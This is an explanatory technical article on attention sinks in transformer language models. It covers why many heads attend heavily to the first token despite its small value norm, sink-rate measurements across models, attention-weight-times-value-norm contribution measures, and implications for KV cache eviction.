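# Attention sinks and the first token's small value norm: why language models attend heavily to a token that adds little to the output

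## How a causal attention head combines tokens

In most transformer language models, many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, yet that token adds almost nothing to the heads' output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that in Llama 405B, a very large open model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), Cunningham and Muça Cirone plotted two heads of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the first token received heavy attention but contributed a very small share of the output.

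### Tokens, layers and heads

Most current language models use the transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. These models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a position in the text, numbered here from 1. Some papers count from 0, so their "position zero" is position 1 here. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training.

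The residual stream is a running vector at each position. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. GPT-3 (2020) stacks 96 such layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

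The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers in a residual stream of 512. Models with seven billion parameters typically use 128 numbers per head. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much attention position i gives to token j. The value at position j is the information that the head carries to position i.

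Elhage and colleagues stress that the tokens a head moves information from are determined separately from the information it moves. The query and key matrices determine the source tokens, while the value matrix, together with an output matrix described below, determines what is moved. The design therefore allows a token to have a key that matches almost every query and a value close to zero.

### The attention formula

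For each pair of positions the head computes a score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their dimension d:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because of a simple piece of statistics. If the entries of the query and the key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores grow with the dimension. They suspected that very large scores would leave the next step, the softmax, with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax turns scores into attention weights:

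aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₘ), summed over all m ≤ i

The head's output at position i is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

oᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Most recent models add position information with rotary embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position but does not rotate the values. The distance between two tokens can therefore change the attention weight between them without changing the value vector that the weight multiplies.

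Suppose a head at position 3 has scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the three tokens it can attend to. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The first token's score is 3 higher than the second's, so its weight is about 20 times as large.

The weights always sum to 1 because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. Lowering all three scores by 10 leaves the weights at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels. A head therefore cannot give zero attention to every token, even when none of them matches well. If all the scores are equal, each of the i tokens receives a weight of 1/i. At position 1,000 this is 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the baseline for judging a figure like 80%.

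A head's attention weights are never negative and sum to 1. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) concluded that attention a head has no use for must still go to some token. They called a token that collects a large share of this attention, regardless of the text's content, an "attention sink". The same constraint makes the output oᵢ a weighted average of the value vectors, so it can come close to zero only if the weight sits on short value vectors, or if longer ones point in opposing directions and cancel.

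Some designs let the attention weights sum to less than 1. Softmax-off-by-one, which Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Xiao and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to placing an extra token at the front whose key and value are all zeros. The extra token's score is 0 for any query, so it adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and its zero value adds nothing to the output. With the lowered scores of −6, −9 and −10, the three real tokens would together receive less than 0.3% of the attention, compared with 100% under the ordinary softmax.

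According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS replaces the fixed 1 with a learned term. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term and Qwen3-Next as one that instead gates the attention output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) analyses a variant that drops the normalisation entirely and sets every negative score to zero, so the weights can all be zero at once. Some transformers therefore do without the sum-to-one rule of standard softmax attention.

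### The causal mask and the first position

Both sums above stop at position i because a language model learns by predicting each next token, and it would learn nothing useful if a position could draw on the tokens that follow it. Vaswani and colleagues prevent this with a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions receive no weight. A table of the weights, with one row for each attending position and one column for each token it attends to, has zeros everywhere above the diagonal.

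Under the causal mask, position 1 is the only position that all the others can attend to, and it can attend only to itself. Its one weight is therefore a₁₁ = 1, and the head's output there is v₁, whatever the query and key are. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's vectors at every layer therefore depend on that token alone, as if an ordinary feed-forward network had computed them from its embedding.

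The token at position 1 differs between models. Many models, including Llama and Mistral (*What Makes Position Zero Special?*, 2026), put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, which carries no content from the text. In models without a BOS token, the first token is just the first piece of the text. The first token can also differ between training and use. Xiao and colleagues report that Llama-2's training data had a start marker before each paragraph, but the text was cut into chunks afterwards, so a more or less random token usually occupied the first position.

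### The output matrix

A head's output has perhaps 128 entries and the residual stream has thousands, so the output matrix maps the smaller vector to the larger size. In the original description, the layer joins the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results. Heads in the same layer therefore work independently.

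A head's output can also be split into contributions from single tokens, because multiplying a weighted sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term by the matrix and then summing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define the projected value vector ṽⱼ as token j's value vector multiplied by the head's block of the output matrix. The head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ to the residual stream at position i, and token j contributes aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ to that sum.

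The distinction between vⱼ and ṽⱼ matters for any claim about length because a matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. For example, a matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.5). The two value vectors start with equal length, but afterward one is four times as long as the other, a difference that cannot be seen by measuring vⱼ alone.

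### Two ways to measure length

Papers on short value vectors measure vector length with two different norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the vector (3, −4), the L1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) use L1 for value vectors in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, and Gu and colleagues use L2.

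For any vector with d entries, the two satisfy

L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d · L2

With d = 2, the example gives 5 ≤ 7 ≤ 7.07. The two norms are equal when only one entry is nonzero, and they differ most when all entries have the same absolute value. In a head with 128-entry value vectors, √d is about 11.3, so a vector's L1 norm can be about eleven times its L2 norm. Values from two papers may therefore not be comparable if one reports L1 norms and the other L2.

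Barbero and colleagues state the inequality in a footnote and regard the choice of norm as unimportant for their mathematical argument about collapsing representations. They are right about that argument, but the choice can matter when ranking tokens. For example, (3, −4) is longer than (5.5, 0) under the L1 norm (7 versus 5.5) but shorter under the L2 norm (5 versus 5.5).

### RMSNorm

Heads in current models do not read the residual stream directly. They read a rescaled copy, and the usual method of rescaling is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides a vector x with n entries by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain g:

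RMSNorm(x) = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ g, where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The root mean square is the L2 norm divided by √n, so before the gain is applied, RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction and sets its length to √n. For example, (3, −4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and (300, −400) has one of 354, but both become (0.85, −1.13).

The gain changes this slightly because it stretches some axes more than others. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the final outputs always lie on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gain. That shape is the same for every token, so normalization still removes the size of x. A residual stream vector can therefore become a thousand times longer without lengthening the token's key or value.

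Changing a single entry has a different effect because it alters the vector's direction. RMSNorm with a gain of 1 leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), shrinking the large entry to a moderate size and the others to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues describe this effect for first tokens whose residual stream has a few enormous entries.

The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. Zhang and Sennrich found that leaving out the subtraction cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model, with comparable results. Su and colleagues report that RMSNorm placed before each part of a layer has since largely replaced the original arrangement.

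### The key-value cache and eviction

A language model generates text one token at a time. Because of the causal mask, a new token cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software computes them once and stores them in memory, in the key-value cache. Each new token adds one key and one value per head in every layer, and its query attends to everything in the cache. Guo and colleagues note that memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of texts processed at once. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each key and value has 128 numbers. One token therefore takes up 262,144 numbers, or about half a megabyte at two bytes per number, and a text of 4,096 tokens needs about two gigabytes.

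Eviction limits the cache's size by permanently deleting some tokens' keys and values. Usually, an eviction method fixes the number of tokens to keep, scores each cached token's importance, and drops those with the lowest scores. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) defines the ideal set of retained tokens as the one whose attention output is closest to that of the full cache. Finding that set exactly at every step would take far too much computation, so practical methods use rules of thumb, and many use attention weights as the importance score.

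*MomentKV* (2026) points out that when a token is evicted, its weight is redistributed among the remaining tokens, because the weights must still sum to 1. Each remaining weight grows by the factor 1 / (1 − a), where a is the weight of the evicted token. In the example with scores of 4, 1 and 0, evicting the first token removes a weight of 0.936 and multiplies the other two by almost 16. They rise from 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.731 and 0.269, although their scores have not changed.

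## What an attention sink is and how often it occurs

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, define attention sinks as tokens that attract disproportionate attention regardless of their semantic relevance. For Su and colleagues, the essential property is that a sink gets far more attention than its meaning or its use for the task would explain. A large attention weight, which is easy to measure, is therefore not enough to identify a sink. Identifying one also takes evidence that the token is uninformative. Researchers began to collect such evidence in 2019, four years before the term "attention sink" existed.

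### Null attention and no-ops

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads the share was more than 97%. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens, so the first token would have received about 14% if every position had spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could attend to. Vig and Belinkov had the impression that tokens attended to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant. They did not test this interpretation, but they called the pattern "null attention" and excluded it from their other measurements as uninformative.

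*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar idea in BERT, a Google model. BERT has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole text. The token that drew the most attention was the separator that marks the end of each passage, rather than the first token. Separators received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, although two separators in a 128-token segment would receive only 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

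Clark and colleagues found that heads at the separator give more than 90% of their attention to separators. This is evidence against the explanation that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other tokens to read, because those heads should then attend broadly over the passage. In one head with a known function, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the right verb 87% of the time. The function does not apply to words that are not nouns, and in this head they mostly attend to the separator.

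In their last test, Clark and colleagues used gradients to measure how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. The researchers concluded that the separator serves as a "no-op" when a head's function does not apply. But the gradients support this only for small changes in the weights, so they do not show what would happen if the separator were missing.

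Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term "attention sink" in 2023, replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks. Llama-2 still attended heavily to the line breaks, so the tokens' position mattered more than their meaning.

### Sinks that carry information

A head that adds almost nothing to the output can have much the same attention weights as a head that copies one important vector to every position. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases by looking at value vectors. They prove that if a head gives nearly all its attention to one token and its output is close to zero, that token's value vector must also be close to zero, because the other tokens get too little weight to cancel a long value vector. If the value vector has an ordinary length, the head adds roughly the same vector at every position, which they call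 "broadcast".

Both cases occur in DINOv2-G, a large image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. One group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times as long as the baseline. Another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length. Setting the sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the final patch representations for sinks in the first group but did change them for sinks in the second.

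These results come from image models, where every patch can attend to every other patch, so a sink can gather information from the whole image. The first token of a causal language model cannot do this because it attends only to itself. If it is a BOS token, its value vector in a given head is the same for every text. A head could still use it to add a constant vector to its output, but not to pass on information about the text that follows.

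### The sink rate

Early papers showed sinks in pictures of attention weights, which is impractical for a model with a thousand heads. Gu and colleagues therefore defined a single number for a whole model. For a text of T tokens, they first average the attention that each head gives to the first token over all positions:

α₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₁ + … + a_T1) / T

The first term is always 1, so α₁ lies between 1/T and 1. A head counts as a sink head if α₁ exceeds a threshold ε. The sink rate is the percentage of such heads among all L layers with H heads each:

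Sink₁(ε) = 100% × (number of heads with α₁ > ε) / (L × H)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and in one head their attention weights on the first token are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.45, so the head counts as having a sink there at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.8. For a sink at a later position k, the average covers only the tokens from k to the last position, T, because earlier tokens can't attend to it.

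Gu and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 and T = 64 and averaged the results over 100 texts. If each of the 64 tokens spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, α₁ would be 0.074, so the threshold is about four times the even share. They say there is no principled way to find the best threshold. Measured sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer, especially at high thresholds, so they chose 0.3 as a compromise between strictness and stability. The sink rate uses only attention weights, so a head that read something useful from the first token would count the same as an idle one.

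The rate is a share of heads and is easy to confuse with sink mass, which is a share of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an average sink mass of 46.7% for a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in the layer where the sink was strongest.

Under another criterion, described by Su and colleagues, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, for example 1,000. The weights at each position sum to 1, so the average total is also 1. With a factor of 1,000, a sink needs a total above 1,000, which is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. The other criterion can therefore find sinks in short texts where this one cannot. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the first token would need an average weight above about 0.24.

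### Natural, random and repeated text

Gu and colleagues measured sink rates on natural text, on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and on one random token repeated 64 times. The results, in percent of heads, were:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
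| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

For LLaMA3-8B, 99.02% is about 1,014 of 1,024 heads. Most of these heads still attend heavily to the first token when the text is meaningless, which is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on what the text says. Content does matter in Mistral-7B, though, where the sink rate fell by 22 percentage points on random tokens. Sink rates were similar across 17 kinds of natural text, including computer code, court opinions and emails.

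The zeros for repeated tokens follow from how these models represent position. Mistral and LLaMA add no position information to the embeddings, so 64 copies of a token start with identical residual stream vectors. Their value vectors in the first layer are therefore identical too, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. This makes the attention output the same at every position, and so is the output of the feed-forward network. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the copies stay identical throughout the model.

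The first token of a normal text differs from the others in having massive activations, extremely large entries in a few dimensions of its residual stream. Among identical copies, every token has them, and the attention that would have gone to one sink spreads over all of them. Without any position encoding, each copy at position t receives a weight of exactly 1/t. Rotary embedding makes the weights uneven, but Gu and colleagues prove an upper limit. If no score is larger in size than ξ, the weight of any one copy is at most

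e^(2ξ) / (e^(2ξ) + t − 1)

This limit falls to zero as the text grows, but it may be too high to be informative at 64 tokens, where it is still 0.86 with ξ = 3. The measured zeros are therefore stronger evidence for these models than the proof is.

GPT2-XL is the exception because it adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding, so copies of a token at different positions already differ before the first layer. The sink in this model moves with the position vector. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors of positions 1 and 5 in the repeated text, the first token's sink rate dropped from 62.28% to 1.44%, and the fifth token's rose to 57.63%.

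### Model size and the choice of threshold

Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. Further training to turn a base model into a chat model usually changes the sink rate little. The rate fell from 99.02% to 98.85% in LLaMA3-8B, although it fell from 97.49% to 88.34% in Mistral-7B. The OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size but perform about equally well, so a higher sink rate does not mean a better model.

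Whether sinks become more common with size depends on the measurement. At a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase only in the Pythia family, and LLaMA2-13B had a slightly lower rate than LLaMA2-7B (91.69% versus 92.47%). With rates this close to 100%, there is little room for an increase. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family, with 170 prompts that began with a BOS token:

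| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The share of sink heads rises with model size, as Barbero and colleagues had predicted. However, three models are a small sample, and they differ in depth and number of heads as well as in parameters. The number of heads below the threshold also rises, from about 550 in the 8B model to about 3,500 in the 405B model, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

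Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the BOS token, but the measurements they cite are the shares of heads given above. A sink rate of 78.29% at a threshold of 0.8 implies that the token receives at least 63% of the attention on average (0.7829 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63). The true figure could be close to 80%, but the sink rate does not establish that.

Gu and colleagues report a sink rate of 99.02% for LLaMA3-8B, while Barbero and colleagues report 45.97% for Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model with the same number of layers and heads. The most obvious difference between the two measurements is the threshold, which was 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If that were the only difference, about 53% of the heads would give the first token an average weight between those values, but the model versions and prompts also differed. A sink rate is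 therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, text length and starting token.

The choice of layers has a smaller effect on the measured rate. Attention in the first layers is mostly local. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that recent tokens receive more attention in the first two layers and the initial token dominates after that. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports rates for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. At a threshold of 0.3, the rate is 70.43% when the first layer is left out and 84.54% when the first eight are. At 0.4, the rates are 61.21% and 73.37%.

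The share of attention the first token receives also depends on chance, at least in small models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports three training runs of the same small model, with the same data and schedule, in which the first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention. Someone comparing two small models trained once each could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a design choice.

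### Sinks on other tokens

The first token is the most common sink but not always the only one. Xiao and colleagues found that several initial tokens act as sinks in Llama-2, which they attribute to the lack of a consistent starting token in training. Gu and colleagues note that sinks also appear on periods and newlines, often the first period or newline in a text. These sinks have no fixed position and differ between models, so a sink rate for position 1 does not count them.

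Another kind of sink forms later in the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found tokens that become sinks in the middle layers, remain sinks for a varying number of layers and receive less attention than the main sink. The main sink weakens in the same layers. Secondary sinks can form distinct levels that differ in strength and in how many layers they last, with three levels in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B. If attention to the first token falls in the middle layers, the heads have not necessarily become more active, because some of that attention may have moved to another sink.

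In other architectures, a token's type can matter more than its position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) studied NLLB-200, a translation model whose sinks are punctuation marks and the tag that names the language. Punctuation receives attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data. Such sinks are easy to filter out of an analysis because a list of tokens is enough to identify them.

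A period in the middle of a text can attend to earlier tokens, unlike the first token, so it can carry information about the clause it ends. High attention to a period is therefore weaker evidence of a sink than high attention to the first token, unless the period's value vector is short or removing its contribution changes little.

### Recent models that need a different measure

The sink rate relies on every position being able to attend to the first token in every layer, which is no longer true of some recent models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) compared eight models and recorded the layer at which a sink first forms, defined as the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. The average leaves out the first 16 positions, where evenly spread attention would already give the first token a fairly large weight.

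The measure works well in several models. Sinks usually form near layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 3 or 7 in Qwen3-8B, counting layers from 0. Yang and Song repeated the measurement with 24 combinations of thresholds and starting positions, and the median layer stayed the same for both models. The median was less stable for two GLM models, ranging from layer 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1-32B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a sink was already present in the first layer they measured.

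GPT-OSS-20B alternates between full attention and sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Once the first token is outside the window, its weight is zero by design. With a window of 128 tokens, for example, only the first 128 positions could attend to the first token. Even if a head put all its attention on the first token at those positions, the average weight would be 0.5 in a text of 256 tokens and 0.128 in a text of 1,000. The head would fail a threshold of 0.8 in the shorter text and 0.3 in the longer one, although it attended to the first token whenever it could. Yang and Song therefore measured the sink only in full-attention layers.

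The learned term in GPT-OSS's softmax denominator also takes up attention. A low weight on the first token can therefore mean that the head is attending to other tokens or that the learned term has absorbed the attention. Telling these apart requires measuring the term's share as well.

In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and a sink in one of these layers is often absent from the next. With texts of 64 tokens, 45 of 50 prompts produced a sink in at least one full-attention layer, but with 256 tokens only 27 did. In the longer texts, 11 prompts had a sink at layer 15, but no prompt had one at layer 19, the next full-attention layer. Similarly, 11 prompts had a sink at layer 47 and none had one at layer 51. Only 5 of the 27 sinks were still present at the next full-attention layer after they first appeared. An average over the whole network would hide this pattern,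 so results for Qwen3.6 need to be reported by layer and text length.

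## Contribution as attention weight times value norm

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both the attention weight and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) combined the two into one measure and applied it first to BERT.

### The size of one term

A head's output at position i is the sum of the projected value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues write it as

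yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here xⱼ is the vector that the head reads at position j, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and b_V is a fixed vector that some models, including BERT, add to every value. The result f(xⱼ) is the projected value vector ṽⱼ.

Multiplying a vector by a number that is not negative multiplies its length by that number, so the size of token j's term is

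‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖

This equation is exact. The weight depends on both tokens, but the norm depends only on token j, so it is the same for every position that attends to j.

If all the projected value vectors in a head had the same length, the size of each token's term would be proportional to its attention weight. Because the weights sum to 1, each token's share of the summed sizes would equal its weight. Reading attention weights as shares of contribution therefore assumes equal norms. Cunningham and Muça Cirone state this assumption, along with a second one about the vectors' directions. They found that the first fails in Llama-3.1-8B, where tokens with the same attention weight can have very different norms, especially at weights below 0.2. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) plots weights and norms for a stretch of text in Mistral-7B.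 A few tokens rank high on both, but the overall patterns differ.

### A four-token example

Suppose a head attends to four tokens, and the first has a value norm of 0.1 while the others have a norm of 1:

| Token | Attention weight | Value norm | Term size | Share of summed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 35.7% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 21.4% |
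| 4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 14.3% |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.28 | 100% |

The first token receives 80% of the attention but accounts for only about 29% of the summed sizes. The second token contributes more with one eighth as much attention. This happens only when the first token's value norm is less than one eighth of the second's, and 0.1 is just below that limit. A norm this small is realistic, since *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30 for the first token in five open models.

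If the four value vectors are mutually orthogonal (at right angles to each other), none of the terms cancels or reinforces another. The length of the output then follows from the Pythagorean theorem:

√(0.08² + 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.147

If the first value vector also had a norm of 1, the output would have a norm of about 0.81. The first vector's small norm therefore makes the output more than five times shorter.

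The first token's share is a poor guide to how active the head is, because the token can dominate the output even when the head adds very little. If the head gave 99% of its attention to the first token and split the remaining 1% among the other three, the first term would have a size of 0.099 and the other three terms a combined size of 0.01. The first token's share would rise to 91%, but the sum of the sizes would fall from 0.28 to 0.109.

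The summed sizes also limit the length of the output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies diffusion language models (models that generate text by refining many positions over several steps), derives this limit from the triangle inequality:

‖oᵢ‖ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖vⱼ‖

In the example, the output length of 0.147 is below the limit of 0.28. When the sum is small, the output must be short, so a head that attends mainly to tokens with short value vectors is approximately a no-op. The output can also be short when the sum is large, because long terms can cancel.

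Some papers divide a term's size by the length of the output instead of by the summed sizes. In the example, this gives 0.08 / 0.147, or 54%, for the first token. The four ratios add up to about 190%, so they are not shares of a whole, and the 54% cannot be compared with the 29%. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) uses such a ratio for models that process both images and text. In models with full attention, sinks among the image tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the output. In the sliding-window layers of Gemma-4, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, so the same attention pattern affected the output substantially.

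### Separators in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed all 144 heads of BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads) on 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. Each sequence contained two consecutive paragraphs, and the average length was 122 tokens. BERT places a special marker at the start of each sequence, in addition to the separators.

Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the norms vary enough to matter. Within a head, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was on average 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The norms of the input vectors varied less, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean. The researchers concluded that most of the variation comes from f, which stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others in the heads they examined.

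A spread of 22% is small compared with the differences between attention weights, which can be a hundredfold or more, so attention weights may still be a reasonable rough guide for ordinary tokens. But separators, the opening marker, commas and periods received large attention weights even though their products ‖a f(x)‖ were generally small.

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, between attention weights and value norms. The correlation is −1 if larger weights always go with smaller norms, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

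| Token type | Number of pairs | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 34.9 million | −0.69 |
| Opening marker | 17.4 million | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | 182.8 million | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | 1,944.9 million | −0.06 |

An appendix to the paper instead describes these correlations as comparing weights averaged over all attending positions with averaged products. The number of pairs does not fit such averaging, which would give only about 143,000 pairs for the opening marker. Without averaging, the 992 sequences contain about 121,000 tokens that each attend to an opening marker in 144 heads, which gives 17.4 million individual weights.

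A separator's norm in a given head is the same for every token that attends to it, so the correlation of −0.69 depends largely on differences between heads. The separator's norm tends to be small in heads that attend heavily to it. The small products of weight and norm are the direct evidence that the separator contributes little. The correlation alone does not prove this, because the weight could rise by more than the norm falls.

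### Support for the no-op reading

Clark and colleagues interpreted attention to the separator as a no-op, partly because the gradients for that attention were small. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it was still unclear whether a head that put a large weight on the separator collected little information. The small products of attention weight and value norm show that it did, which supports the no-op interpretation.

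The short vectors also explain the small gradients. If g is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the head's output, the error changes with the weight aᵢⱼ at the rate g · f(xⱼ). The magnitude of this rate is at most ‖g‖ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖, so it is small whenever the projected value vector is short enough. The gradients and the norms are therefore not independent evidence. The norms still add information, because multiplying the norm by the attention weight measures what the separator contributes at the weight it actually receives.

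One can also take gradients with respect to the vectors instead of the weights. Kobayashi and colleagues note that these gradients have the opposite problem, because they reflect the weight but ignore the vector's length.

BERT has no causal mask, and its separators are in the middle and at the end of the text. A token can therefore receive a large attention weight and have a short value vector without a causal mask and at positions other than the first. The correlation between attention weight and value norm was weaker for the opening marker than for the separators.

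Common words, like special tokens, tend to have shorter vectors than rare words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked BERT's vocabulary by frequency in the training data, starting with the most common word, and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and norm. It was still 0.69 without special tokens, commas and periods. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06, or 0.28 without those tokens. BERT thus appears to reduce the influence of common words mainly through the norms.

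### Tests of the measure

Word alignment in translation provides an outside check, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times with different random seeds. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the largest weighted norm, and compared their choices with the human alignments. When they matched German words to the English word the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. When they matched German words to the English word the model was about to produce, the rates were 47.7% and 41.4%.

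The improvement has a cause similar to the one in BERT. The marker at the end of the German sentence often receives a large weight but has a short vector, so including the norms keeps it from being chosen over the correct word. The first comparison is less certain than it looks, because the error rate with weights had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points across the five runs. GIZA++, a dedicated alignment program, still did better, with an error rate of 21.0%.

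Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested attention weight times value norm as a measure of token importance in four causal language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure they compared, set the projected value vectors of some tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. With a good measure, removing the highest-ranked tokens should make predictions much worse, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should change them very little. Weight times norm did better than weight alone in both respects, and a measure that also includes direction did better still. The main tests did not remove sink tokens, so they support weight times norm for ordinary tokens but not for the first token.

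Eviction provides a more practical test. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, derive an upper limit on how much a head's output changes when only some tokens stay in the cache:

change ≤ C − (2 − 1/S) · Σ aⱼ ‖ṽⱼ‖₁, summed over the kept tokens

C is the sum of the same products over all tokens, and S is the kept tokens' share of attention before eviction. If S is above one half, the factor in brackets is positive, so keeping tokens with larger products lowers the limit. To bring S above one half, Feng and colleagues fill half of the cache with the tokens that have the largest weights, then choose the rest by weight times norm.

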